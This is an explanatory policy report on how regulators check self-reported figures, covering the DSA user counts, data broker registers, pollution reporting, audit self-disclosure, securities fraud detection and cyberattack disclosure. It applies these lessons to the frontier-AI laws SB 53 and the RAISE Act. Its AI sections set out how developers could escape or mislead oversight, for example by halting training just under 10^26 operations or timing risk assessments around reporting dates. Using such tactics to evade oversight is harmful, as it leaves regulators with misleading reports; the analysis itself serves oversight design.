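Some companies have apparently given up growth to avoid an audit requirement in securities law. American rules have for years required an outside auditor to examine a listed company's financial controls once its public float (the value of the shares that outsiders hold) reaches $75 million, although many companies with low revenue have been exempt above that line since 2020. In a 2009 paper, the accounting researchers Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that companies with a reason to stay below the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, kept fewer shares in outsiders' hands and released more bad news. Investing less is a greater sacrifice than rewriting a merger contract, which suggests that these companies, or their managers, found the audit requirement expensive.

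### User counts and the dispute over Telegram

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes stricter duties on very large online platforms, meaning those with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Unlike the merger rules, it requires platforms to report their size even if they fall below the threshold. They must publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission uses the numbers to decide which platforms to designate as very large.

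The system worked as intended with WhatsApp, whose owner, Meta, published the figure that brought it under the stricter rules. Private messaging doesn't count toward the user threshold, but use of WhatsApp's Channels, which broadcast updates to a wide audience, does. In February 2025, Meta reported an average of about 46.8 million monthly Channels users for the second half of 2024, according to The Star's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million* (2025). The European Commission designated WhatsApp on January 26, 2026, according to its *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). That was almost a year after Meta's filing, so the stricter duties did not apply quickly even though Meta reported its numbers honestly.

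Telegram, a messaging service that also has public channels, reported 41 million EU users in the six months to February 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion for EU tech rules*, 2024), 9 percent below the threshold. The Commission began asking how Telegram had arrived at the number, and a Telegram spokesperson repeated that the service was below the threshold (Silicon UK, *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold*). Officials doubted the figure and were also discussing with the company how to classify a service that combines messaging and channels, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report cited by heise online (*EU examines stricter classification of Telegram*).

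The Commission's Joint Research Centre then started independently estimating Telegram's users, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count*. Later in 2024, the Commission said in a written answer published by the European Parliament that it had not designated Telegram, which remained under the Belgian regulator's supervision.

The public record doesn't establish whether Telegram's figure was wrong. A service could arrive at 41 million by counting correctly, by making a defensible choice about which users belong to the channels, or by choosing whichever method gave a number below 45 million. These explanations are hard to distinguish from outside, and the last two can overlap. But the Commission knew there was a dispute because Telegram had to publish a number even while claiming to be exempt. An antitrust agency gets no such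 number for a merger priced just under the threshold. The Commission could also try to check Telegram's number by counting its users independently, since they are members of the public.

### How governments find the firms that did not register

Where the law gives no number to check, regulators can still compare registers from different states. Data brokers are companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon require them to register, and each broker decides for itself whether it meets the state's definition. In June 2025 two privacy groups, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the four registers and found 291 companies that had registered in at least one of the other states but not in California. The figures were 309 for Vermont, 475 for Oregon and 524 for Texas.

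These companies had not necessarily broken the law. The states define "data broker" differently, and a company might hold no data on one state's residents. The comparison therefore mixes companies that had no duty to register with those that failed to register by mistake or on purpose, and separating them would require asking each company. It also misses brokers that have not registered in any state. It is useful mainly because it takes few resources. Two advocacy groups with no legal powers used public lists to produce hundreds of leads for four state governments.

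California's privacy agency can fine a data broker $200 for each day it fails to register, and it has brought a series of cases, many of which ended in settlements. It sought $46,000 from National Public Data, a Florida background-check company that registered 230 days late, and only after the agency's investigators had contacted it. By then the company was already notorious for an enormous data breach. A daily fine gives a company a reason to register quickly once it learns that the agency has noticed it, but has no effect on a company that expects to go unnoticed.

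California identifies covered companies more systematically under its Transparency in Supply Chains Act. Since 2012, the act has required retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in annual worldwide gross receipts to publish what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. As under SB 53, companies have to recognize that the law applies to them. But each year the state's tax authority, the Franchise Tax Board, also gives the attorney general a list of the companies that appear to be covered, based on their tax returns. A company counts as a retailer or a manufacturer according to the principal business activity it reports on its return.

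The companies still supply the information, but to a different agency for a different purpose. To escape the disclosure law by understating its receipts, a manufacturer would have to file a false tax return, which is much riskier than leaving a page off its website. The list therefore lets the attorney general see which companies have not made the disclosure, at almost no extra cost to the companies.

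In 2015 KnowTheChain, an advocacy project on forced labor, reviewed companies it believed were covered by California's supply chain transparency law and found that most lacked a statement meeting all the requirements. The state doesn't publish its list of covered companies, so reviewers have to guess which ones to include, and their compliance rates are approximate. Weak enforcement is probably the reason compliance is low. The attorney general can ask a court to order a company to publish but can't fine it under the act, so a company that ignores the law risks little more than an order to comply.

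### Where SB 53 and the RAISE Act are exposed

Honest error is a risk mainly near the compute threshold, where the lack of a prescribed counting method matters most. The Telegram dispute is the best guide to how such a case might go, but Telegram had to publish its figure, while a developer that concludes it is just below 10^26 publishes nothing. Neither state would then have a number to question, although outsiders can attempt their own estimates of a model's training compute.

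California is more likely than New York to miss a covered developer that stays silent. Unlike the food-ingredient rules, SB 53 makes that silence illegal, but the state keeps no list of the developers it expects to hear from. Tax returns, which are used to find companies covered by supply-chain rules, could identify those with more than $500 million in revenue, though affiliates are hard to trace. But they don't show which of those companies have trained a frontier model.

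Unreported cases will probably be rarer in AI than in food. Thousands of food ingredients come from more than a thousand companies, many of them obscure, whereas few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and those that do usually want customers to know about it. The companies more likely to go unreported are newcomers that cross the threshold without attracting attention, foreign developers that doubt the law applies to them, and companies that train large models only for their own use.

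Neither law prohibits a developer from arranging to stay under the threshold, but the revenue test gives it little reason to. No sensible company would turn away hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid publishing a framework and risking a $1 million fine, and the affiliate rule prevents a group from escaping coverage by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. A company with $450 million in revenue does have some reason to record a large contract in January instead of December, but this would delay its obligations by only a year.

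Compute is easier to keep below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer can stop a training run at 9.5 × 10^25, or shift compute into having another model write training data, which may not count toward the total. The second option resembles the acquisitions that escaped review because the official measure ignored intangible capital. Stopping early makes the model less capable, just as staying small limited the listed companies' growth, so a developer in a close race would be reluctant to do it. The legal duties are also much lighter than what merging firms try to avoid, which is losing the deal. For these reasons, developers seem unlikely to cluster below 10^26 on the scale that Kepler and colleagues found among mergers while the laws remain this light. Clustering would become more likely if states added expensive duties at the same threshold.

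New York's filing requirement helps most with companies that stay silent about whether the law covers them, because a journalist or competitor can see that a company is missing from DIGIT's list and ask why. California can use the list too, because the two laws define a large frontier developer almost identically. A company that files in New York but publishes no framework in California would be easier to spot than a data broker missing from one of four registers with different definitions. A company that does neither would be as hard to find as before.

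The filing also makes a company decide whether the law covers it. Under SB 53, a company can cross the threshold without anyone there formally considering the question, while in New York a large frontier developer has to file before it can lawfully continue. New York's daily fine for failing to file is five times what California charges an unregistered data broker, but the developers subject to New York's fine have vastly larger budgets.

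It does much less about errors and avoidance. A developer that miscounts, or chooses the most convenient way to count, considers itself outside the law and files nothing. The DSA addresses this by requiring platforms below the threshold to publish their user numbers too.

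## How often firms misreport their own pollution

A firm that accepts that a law covers it can still report false numbers. Pollution is one of the few fields in which researchers can estimate how often that happens, because firms report a physical quantity that others can sometimes measure. Nobody has produced a single misreporting rate for all polluters, but researchers in the United States, China and Norway have compared self-reports with outside measurements or inspections, and several of them found large gaps.

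### Measured discharges and estimated releases

Under the federal Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works that discharges pollutants into a river, lake or sea needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. The plant takes its own samples, on the schedule and by the laboratory methods the permit prescribes. It sends the results to the state or the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in a *discharge monitoring report*, usually every month. It must include any extra samples it took by the approved methods, so it can't lawfully report only its best results. A senior company officer, or a manager the officer has authorized, certifies under penalty of law that the report is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. Knowingly making a false statement is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison for a first conviction.

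Regulators depend heavily on firms' own pollution reports. Shimshack and Ward (2002) note that inspectors visit paper mills but that self-reporting is the main source of information about the mills' effluent. A plant that honestly reports a figure above its limit gives the regulator evidence of its own violation, so it has a strong reason to report a lower figure.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, and more than 21,000 industrial facilities now report to it, according to ProPublica. Facilities decide for themselves whether they are above certain size and chemical-use thresholds. Those above the thresholds report once a year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released to air, water and land. The inventory sets no limits on releases, so a large release is not in itself a violation, and the main pressure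 on the company is publicity.

The inventory also does not require a company to measure anything new. A company that already has monitoring data uses them. Otherwise it makes a reasonable estimate, often by multiplying its output by an industry-average emission rate or by subtracting the amount of a chemical it can account for from the amount it bought. Suppose a plant buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent, estimates that 60,000 pounds ended up in its products and sends 35,000 to a waste contractor. It reports the remaining 5,000 pounds as released to the air. If the products actually contained 63,000 pounds, 5 percent more than estimated, the true release was 2,000 pounds and the company reported two and a half times that amount. The owner, operator or a senior manager signs the form, but certifies only that the amounts are accurate based on reasonable estimates.

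Errors of this kind can make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica's reporters found inventory figures that seemed to show dangerous emissions nobody had acted on. They prepared to investigate, but the releases turned out not to have happened.

### Reports compared with independent monitors

The EPA also runs air monitors, which record the concentration of some of the same chemicals near industrial sites. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared those readings with the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. The plants had reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

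This comparison has a weakness, because monitors also pick up chemicals from vehicles and from plants too small to report, so a concentration can stay high even after a factory has cut its emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also tested the reported numbers themselves. In many large sets of naturally occurring figures, 1 is the first digit about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent of the time, a pattern called Benford's law. If the monitors' readings follow this kind of pattern, accurate reports of the same chemical should too. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly, but so may people who guess or round, which the inventory allows. A failed test is therefore evidence of inaccurate figures, not necessarily dishonest ones. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied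 digit tests to reported lead emissions and found that accuracy improved over time.

Much larger discrepancies appear in some individual industries. Oil & Gas Watch's *New Study* describes a comparison between the benzene levels that monitors measured around refineries and the levels that a computer model predicted from reported emissions. The two differed by a factor of up to 28. Oil & Gas Watch is an advocacy group's news service, 28 is the worst case, and some of the benzene may have come from other sources, but rounding is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

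Companies and cities can also make accurate readings unrepresentative. Under the Clean Air Act, many official monitors take a sample only once every six days, on dates that are known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality in monitored areas on sampling days and on the days between them. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so air quality should be similar on both sets of days if nobody reacts to the schedule. Zou found significantly worse air on the unmonitored days and attributed the difference to short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days. The reductions were largest in high-pollution periods, when a city was most likely to break the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

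According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps were strongly associated with wood products and mining. These gaps could occur without anyone filing a false number, because every official reading could be correct while the average that regulators calculated from them was too low.

The clearest measurement of false readings comes from China, where local governments reported air pollution to the central government until it introduced automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution before and after the switch, which cities made on different days. Real pollution does not normally jump on the day a new monitor is installed, so a sudden change in the reported figure must come from the reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10 (airborne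 particles up to 10 micrometers wide) rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier ones had been about a quarter too low.

The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) shows that city officials, not companies, were responsible for the misreporting, so the 35 percent can't simply be applied to factories. The officials had the same conflict of interest, however, because they reported on a problem for which their superiors held them responsible. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities that were actually more polluted, so regulators had the least reliable reports where the air was worst. After the switch to automated monitoring, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures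 had led them to protect themselves too little.

Automation may not have ended the problem, because companies operate the new stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, found that recorded pollution dropped noticeably around the time cities signed contracts with the firms assigned to run their monitors.

### Norway's random test of self-audits

Telle's experiment in Norway comes closest to measuring a misreporting rate among companies. In 2007 the Norwegian environmental agency began enforcing its rules on hazardous substances in manufactured goods imported from Asia, such as electronics, toys and construction products. It knew of about 2,000 importers and could check only a small fraction each year. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes how the agency, which Telle advised, grouped the importers by type, size and potential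 harm, then randomly chose which firms in each group would receive an inspection, a self-audit or nothing.

Both kinds of audit used the same form, about eight pages long, with questions on the firm's knowledge of the rules, the contents of its products and its handling of waste. In a self-audit the firm filled in the form and mailed it back, while in an on-site audit a government official visited and filled it in. An official then evaluated each form and recorded whether the firm had broken any rule. Because the agency assigned the audits at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of real violations.

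Between 2008 and 2010 the agency completed 114 on-site audits and 420 self-audits. It found at least one violation in 54 percent of the firms that an official visited, but in only 30 percent of those that audited themselves. If the on-site audits were accurate, self-audits missed 44 percent of the firms that were breaking the rules. Telle's paper gives the shortfall as 80 percent, which is how much higher the violation rate was in on-site audits than in self-audits. Inspectors also miss violations, so the true shortfall could be greater.

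Telle calls the result evidence of evasion but acknowledges that firms may not have known the rules, perhaps by choice. That is plausible, because the agency had barely enforced them before 2007. The agency also did not record how serious each violation was, so some of the violations firms left out may have been trivial. The experiment covered importers' products, not factory emissions, which Norwegian plants report annually under a permit.

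On-site audits also reduced later violations more than self-audits did. Among firms that the agency had not audited the year before, 41 percent were in violation. The rate was 28 percentage points lower after an on-site audit and 12 points lower after a self-audit. A letter warning some firms that audits would become more frequent made no measurable difference. Telle suggests this is because the agency normally sends a warning before it punishes anyone, so a firm can safely wait to comply until it is caught.

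### Penalty relief for firms that report themselves

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced penalties for firms that find and disclose their own violations. Civil penalties for pollution have two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one meant to recover the money the firm saved by not complying. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the firm meets all nine of the policy's conditions, and 75 percent of it if the firm meets all but the requirement to have found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program. It may still collect the money saved. The agency also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of firms that qualify.

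To qualify, the firm must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it and before the government or a third party would probably have found it. In most cases, it must correct the violation within 60 days. It must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations, breaches of existing orders, and violations that caused serious harm or may have presented an imminent danger.

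The remaining condition, that the discovery be voluntary, matters most for self-certification. Violations found through legally required monitoring do not qualify. A water plant that finds an illegal discharge in its monthly samples gets no discount for reporting it, because the law already requires the report. The policy therefore rewards firms for looking where the law doesn't make them look, and relies on the threat of punishment to keep routine reports honest.

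Since December 2015, most firms have made these disclosures through an online portal that handles the simplest cases automatically. A firm that discloses a qualifying violation of the 1986 right-to-know law, and certifies that it has corrected the violation and met every condition, receives an electronic notice that it owes no civil penalty. The notice is valid only if the disclosure is accurate, and the EPA checks a sample of disclosures. For other violations, the firm receives only an acknowledgment, and the EPA decides whether to reduce the penalty if it later considers enforcement.

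The policy is still in force, and the number of firms using it has changed little in recent years. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) put disclosures through the portal at about 545 a year, more than half of them under the right-to-know law. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report* (2026) counts 538 disclosures or new-owner agreements in the 2025 fiscal year, covering 957 facilities.

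The agency's leaders now want to rely on the approach more. A December 2025 memo told enforcement staff to prioritize quick compliance and listed voluntary "find and fix" programs among the preferred tools. Mondaq's *EPA Enforcement In 2026 Expected To Be Heavily Influenced By Pritzlaff Memo* notes that the memo also suspended the use of advanced monitoring and third-party audits in settlements, two of the ways the agency could check what firms told it. Observers disagree about how much enforcement remains. The EPA reports concluding 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. But inspectors may have opened many of those cases much earlier, and Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Making America Polluted Again* (2026), a watchdog report based on the agency's records, found that enforcement activity fell across almost all of the agency's legal mandates in 2025.

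### What firms confess, and how they behave afterwards

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compares 137 cases from 1994 to 1999 in which firms disclosed violations under the EPA's Audit Policy with more than 18,000 cases that the EPA brought by its usual methods. The disclosed cases contained about 3,400 violations, and 91.5 percent of these were failures to report or keep records, compared with 17 percent of violations in the usual cases. The average penalty before any discount was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, $17,800 for one that the EPA handled in its own administrative system, and $527,236 for one that went to court.

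A few large disclosures account for much of the total. The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites, most of them failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. To check whether such cases distorted the result, Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each record, and more than 70 percent of the disclosed cases still concerned reporting.

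One explanation for why more firms don't disclose their violations is the structure of the discount, which removes only the part of the penalty based on gravity. Call the total penalty F, the gravity-based share x, and the chance that the EPA would discover the violation anyway p. A firm that discloses pays F(1 − x), while a firm that stays silent can expect to pay pF, so disclosure is cheaper only when p is greater than 1 − x. In GTE's case gravity made up 98 percent of the penalty, so disclosure was cheaper if the company thought its chance of being discovered was above 2 percent. For a plant that saved a lot of money by not installing pollution equipment, gravity might make up only half the penalty, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50 percent. Because F cancels out, doubling every penalty would not persuade more firms to disclose.

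Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider whether firms confess to small failings to satisfy the regulator and draw attention away from larger ones, but had no data to test this. Firms might also fear that admitting illegal emissions would invite private lawsuits.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the relief they received seemed justified. In an earlier version of the study, facilities that made the commitment had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with a history of problems. In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short said that regulators do more to help firms keep such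 promises by watching them than by warning them.

Both pairs of researchers could be right. Firms that disclose a missing form may well be conscientious and improving, while the most serious polluters may never disclose anything. If so, regulators could use disclosures to identify firms that need less attention, but they could infer very little from a firm's silence. The policy's own effect would also remain uncertain, since well-run firms with clean records might have improved without it.

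The missing forms are also more relevant to AI than the phrase "small potatoes" suggests, because the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of filing and publishing documents. The misreporting rate includes reports that a firm should have filed and did not. One section of the 1986 law, which requires firms to notify authorities that they hold dangerous chemicals, accounts for 58 percent of the disclosed violations and essentially none of those in the EPA's ordinary cases. Either inspectors were not finding these missing notices or the agency was not pursuing them. Neither AI act specifies lower penalties for companies that report their own violations, although an attorney general could take self-reporting into account.

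### Why a low rate of reported violations is weak evidence

If 3 percent of the firms in an industry report a violation in a given year, perhaps 3 percent had one and all of them reported it. Or perhaps 30 percent had one, half of those noticed it, and a fifth of those that noticed reported it. The reported rate is the product of the true violation rate, the share of violators that notice the violation, and the share of those that report it. An agency that sees only the reports can't separate the three.

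An increase in reported violations is just as ambiguous. Disclosures to the EPA rose by 75 percent in the first few years of its online portal, according to Winston & Strawn. More firms may have been breaking the law, but it is more likely that disclosing violations had become easier. Ranking firms by their own reports would also place a candid firm below an equally bad one that conceals its violations. In Norway, 70 percent of importers followed the rules according to their self-audits, but 46 percent did according to official visits.

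All the studies that overcame this problem had a second source for the same facts, such as an air monitor, a satellite, an automatic instrument or an official with a copy of the form. The digit test needs the least outside information, but it requires thousands of numbers and can only raise suspicion.

### The risk summaries that California receives

By default, large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their internal-use risks every quarter. These summaries resemble the Toxics Release Inventory more than the discharge reports, since developers may choose how to estimate the risk and the law sets no limit on it. But a factory must state its releases in pounds of a named chemical, and an outside monitor can sometimes detect that chemical in the air. There is no agreed unit for the risk that a company's own staff and systems will cause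 a catastrophe with an unreleased model, and no instrument outside the company measures it.

Because the inventory is public, ProPublica could discover that alarming figures in it were wrong. The public cannot correct the confidential summaries in this way.

The Norwegian design would transfer better to frontier AI than the air monitors would. The Office of Emergency Services could write a standard form, which an official would complete inside the company in some quarters and the developer would complete alone in others. There are so few large frontier developers that the office would not need to draw a random sample. But the officials would need access to models, logs and staff, which SB 53 does not give them, and enough expertise to reach their own conclusions instead of copying the developer's.

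The timing of an assessment could also mislead the state, even if nobody lies. A developer that knows when its next summary is due can run its assessment while access to a model is tightly restricted, then relax the restrictions afterwards. Its description of the assessment would be accurate, just as the readings on the sixth day were. For now, the office can compare a summary with the developer's earlier summaries and with its competitors'. That might expose a contradiction, but not an optimistic assumption that all the developers share.

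## How much fraud signed securities filings let through

Company accounts have outside checks that the confidential AI risk summaries lack. A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must publish quarterly and annual reports on its finances and the risks it faces. The company writes the reports, its two most senior executives certify them, and an auditor that the company pays checks the annual accounts. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review some of the published filings and send the companies questions. They don't approve the accounts in advance or inspect the companies' books, so they rely on the executives and auditors for accurate numbers.

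Signed securities filings are the closest precedent for the published AI frameworks. Under securities law, as under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company describes its risks in its own words and is liable if the description is materially false or misleading.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley added after Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in late 2001 after using partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. After another huge fraud came to light at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

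The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no false statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and theft out of the accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation was willful. The certificate makes it harder for executives to blame subordinates for bad numbers, but they still can, because it covers only what they know.

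Congress also created a public board to inspect audit firms and required the audits of financial controls that some companies have stayed small to avoid. It banned retaliation against employees of listed companies who report fraud, required those companies to set up a channel for anonymous complaints, and told the SEC to review each company's filings at least once every three years.

Executives can still bypass these steps. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that, in the year to September 2026, the SEC settled with a former chief financial officer who had directed his company to file its annual report before the auditors gave final approval.

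### Estimating the frauds that nobody caught

As with pollution, the number of known frauds doesn't show how many there were. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the fall of Arthur Andersen to estimate the probability that a fraud is detected.

After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients came under wide suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems Andersen had missed, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were searching for the next Enron. Companies that used other auditors attracted less attention. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could have exposed these frauds but not deterred them.

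If both groups of companies were equally likely to commit fraud, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, then the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches is the exposure rate at the other companies divided by the exposure rate at the former Andersen clients. For example, if fraud came to light at 3 percent of the other companies and 9 percent of the former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

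The sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct. The counts below are calculated from the totals and ratios they report.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
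| Accounts restated for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder class actions for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the measures in the first two rows most, because a new auditor could plausibly find those problems. Such an auditor would be much less likely to find the kind of fraud alleged against the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. Pooling the first two measures gives a detection probability of 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 24 to 45 percent), which means that about two in three frauds went undetected.

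"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates a yearly fraud rate by dividing the share of companies whose frauds eventually came out by the probability of detection. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing by a detection probability of 33 percent gives about 10 percent of large companies in any year, with a range of 7 to 14 percent. That probability was estimated from accounting problems, but the calculation applies it to all securities fraud. Using the 47 percent estimated from class actions would lower the result to about 7 percent.

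The same method suggests that 41 percent of large companies misreported their accounts in an average year, excluding clerical errors. Dyck and colleagues caution that some of this misreporting was probably inconsequential, so the figure is not an estimate of serious fraud.

### What the estimate depends on

The most important assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before the scandal. If they were, their extra fraud would be counted as fraud that normally goes undetected, and the estimate would be too high. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. An earlier study found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but a separate comparison of companies in Texas showed no difference. Former Andersen clients were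 also not significantly more likely to be caught between 2004 and 2006, after the special attention faded.

The other assumption, that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients, is almost certainly false. By one estimate, about a quarter of those clients followed their Andersen audit partner to the new firm. Any fraud that survived the scrutiny is missing from the count, which makes the 10 percent figure too low. The extra attention that other companies received after Enron also lowers the figure, because it probably exposed some frauds that would ordinarily have stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues therefore call 10 percent a lower bound.

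That description may be too confident. A new auditor who fears Andersen's fate might insist on restating accounts over a judgment call that most auditors would accept, and the method would count this as misreporting that usually goes undetected. The class actions also remain allegations, because companies nearly always settle them before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive investors.

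The estimate has also changed since a 2014 draft of the paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which put the detection probability at one-quarter and the share of large companies engaged in fraud at one in seven. Other methods give higher rates. In one survey, chief financial officers said that 18 percent of companies managed their earnings to misrepresent performance. A statistical model of accounting manipulation put the share of chief executives involved at 73 percent and the detection probability at only 6 percent. These studies define misconduct differently, so they don't provide a consensus, but none suggests that most misreporting is detected.

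The evidence on Andersen's clients covers only frauds that began before Sarbanes-Oxley. Dyck and colleagues can't say whether the act reduced fraud. They calculate that the act would cover its compliance costs of $19.9 billion a year if it cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 percent.

### Who exposed the frauds that came out

In an earlier project, the same economists studied who had brought known frauds to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. A draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, gives these shares:

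- employees, 19 percent;
- regulators of particular industries, 16 percent;
- the media, 14 percent;
- auditors, 14 percent;
- the SEC, 6 percent.

Others, including financial analysts and short sellers, exposed the remaining 31 percent of the cases, and no single group exposed more than a fifth. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) reached the same conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, that fraud detection "takes a village" rather than relying on investors, the SEC and auditors.

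The 6 percent figure understates the SEC's usefulness, because an employee or journalist who discovers a fraud often needs an agency with legal powers to act on it. But it shows that reading filings rarely uncovers a fraud. Employees and industry regulators see things that don't appear in the filing, such as sales records or the state of the factory.

According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the 2007 draft, people with an explicit mandate to look for fraud found 35 percent of cases before Sarbanes-Oxley and slightly over half afterwards. The new rules may have helped, but auditors had good reason to be more careful anyway after Andersen's collapse.

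The False Claims Act lets insiders who expose fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards also affected detection, without increasing frivolous lawsuits, and suggested extending them to corporate fraud in general.

### Paying people to report

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to reward people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The reward is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a presumption, in place since December 2020, that a whistleblower will receive the full 30 percent if the award would be $5 million or less and they have done nothing that would count against them. The agency can pay less to someone who took part in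 the misconduct or waited too long to report it, and more to someone who first used the company's own reporting system.

Whistleblower awards come from a fund that violators pay into, so they don't reduce what the SEC returns to investors. But whistleblowers go unpaid if the SEC collects nothing. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower helped staff untangle complicated transactions and identify witnesses but received no payment because the violators had not yet paid anything.

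SEC whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal year 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The SEC then denied all 24 claims that it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, as Whistleblower Network News reported, but awarded more than $158 million to 65 people over the full year. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still sees signs that the agency has become stingier. Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, but the fall in the average award, from about $5.4 million in 2024 to $2.4 million in 2026, supports the point.

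The SEC's whistleblower program paid over $2.2 billion to 444 people from 2011 through the end of fiscal 2024, according to National Law Review. Two years later, the total is about $2.4 billion across more than 550 awards.

Most tips to the SEC produce no results. The agency received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It denied awards to 275 claimants that year, often because investigators had never received or used their information.

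The larger threat to the program is that the SEC is bringing fewer cases. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 456 in 2025 and 784 in 2023. About 16 of the 235 stand-alone actions, less than 7 percent, were against public companies or their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013. The SEC says it is concentrating on individuals and on stronger cases. But awards depend on sanctions, and the sanctions ordered fell to $1.1 billion in 2026 from an adjusted $2.7 billion in 2025. Because the SEC often pays whistleblowers long after bringing a case, the effect on awards may take years to appear.

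### Cyberattacks that investors did not hear about

Companies file accounts every quarter, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An AI developer's duty to report a critical safety incident is more like a listed company's duty to tell investors about a serious cyberattack. In both cases, the company learns of the event first and has to judge whether it is serious enough to report.

In a 2018 paper, *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks, and by about 3.6 percent for withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, and estimated that managers disclose an attack only when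 investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened.

Some of the larger fall may be a reaction to the secrecy itself, since investors who learn that a company hid one problem may suspect it of hiding others. The study also can't include attacks that never became public, so it shows which attacks companies prefer to hide but not how many they hide.

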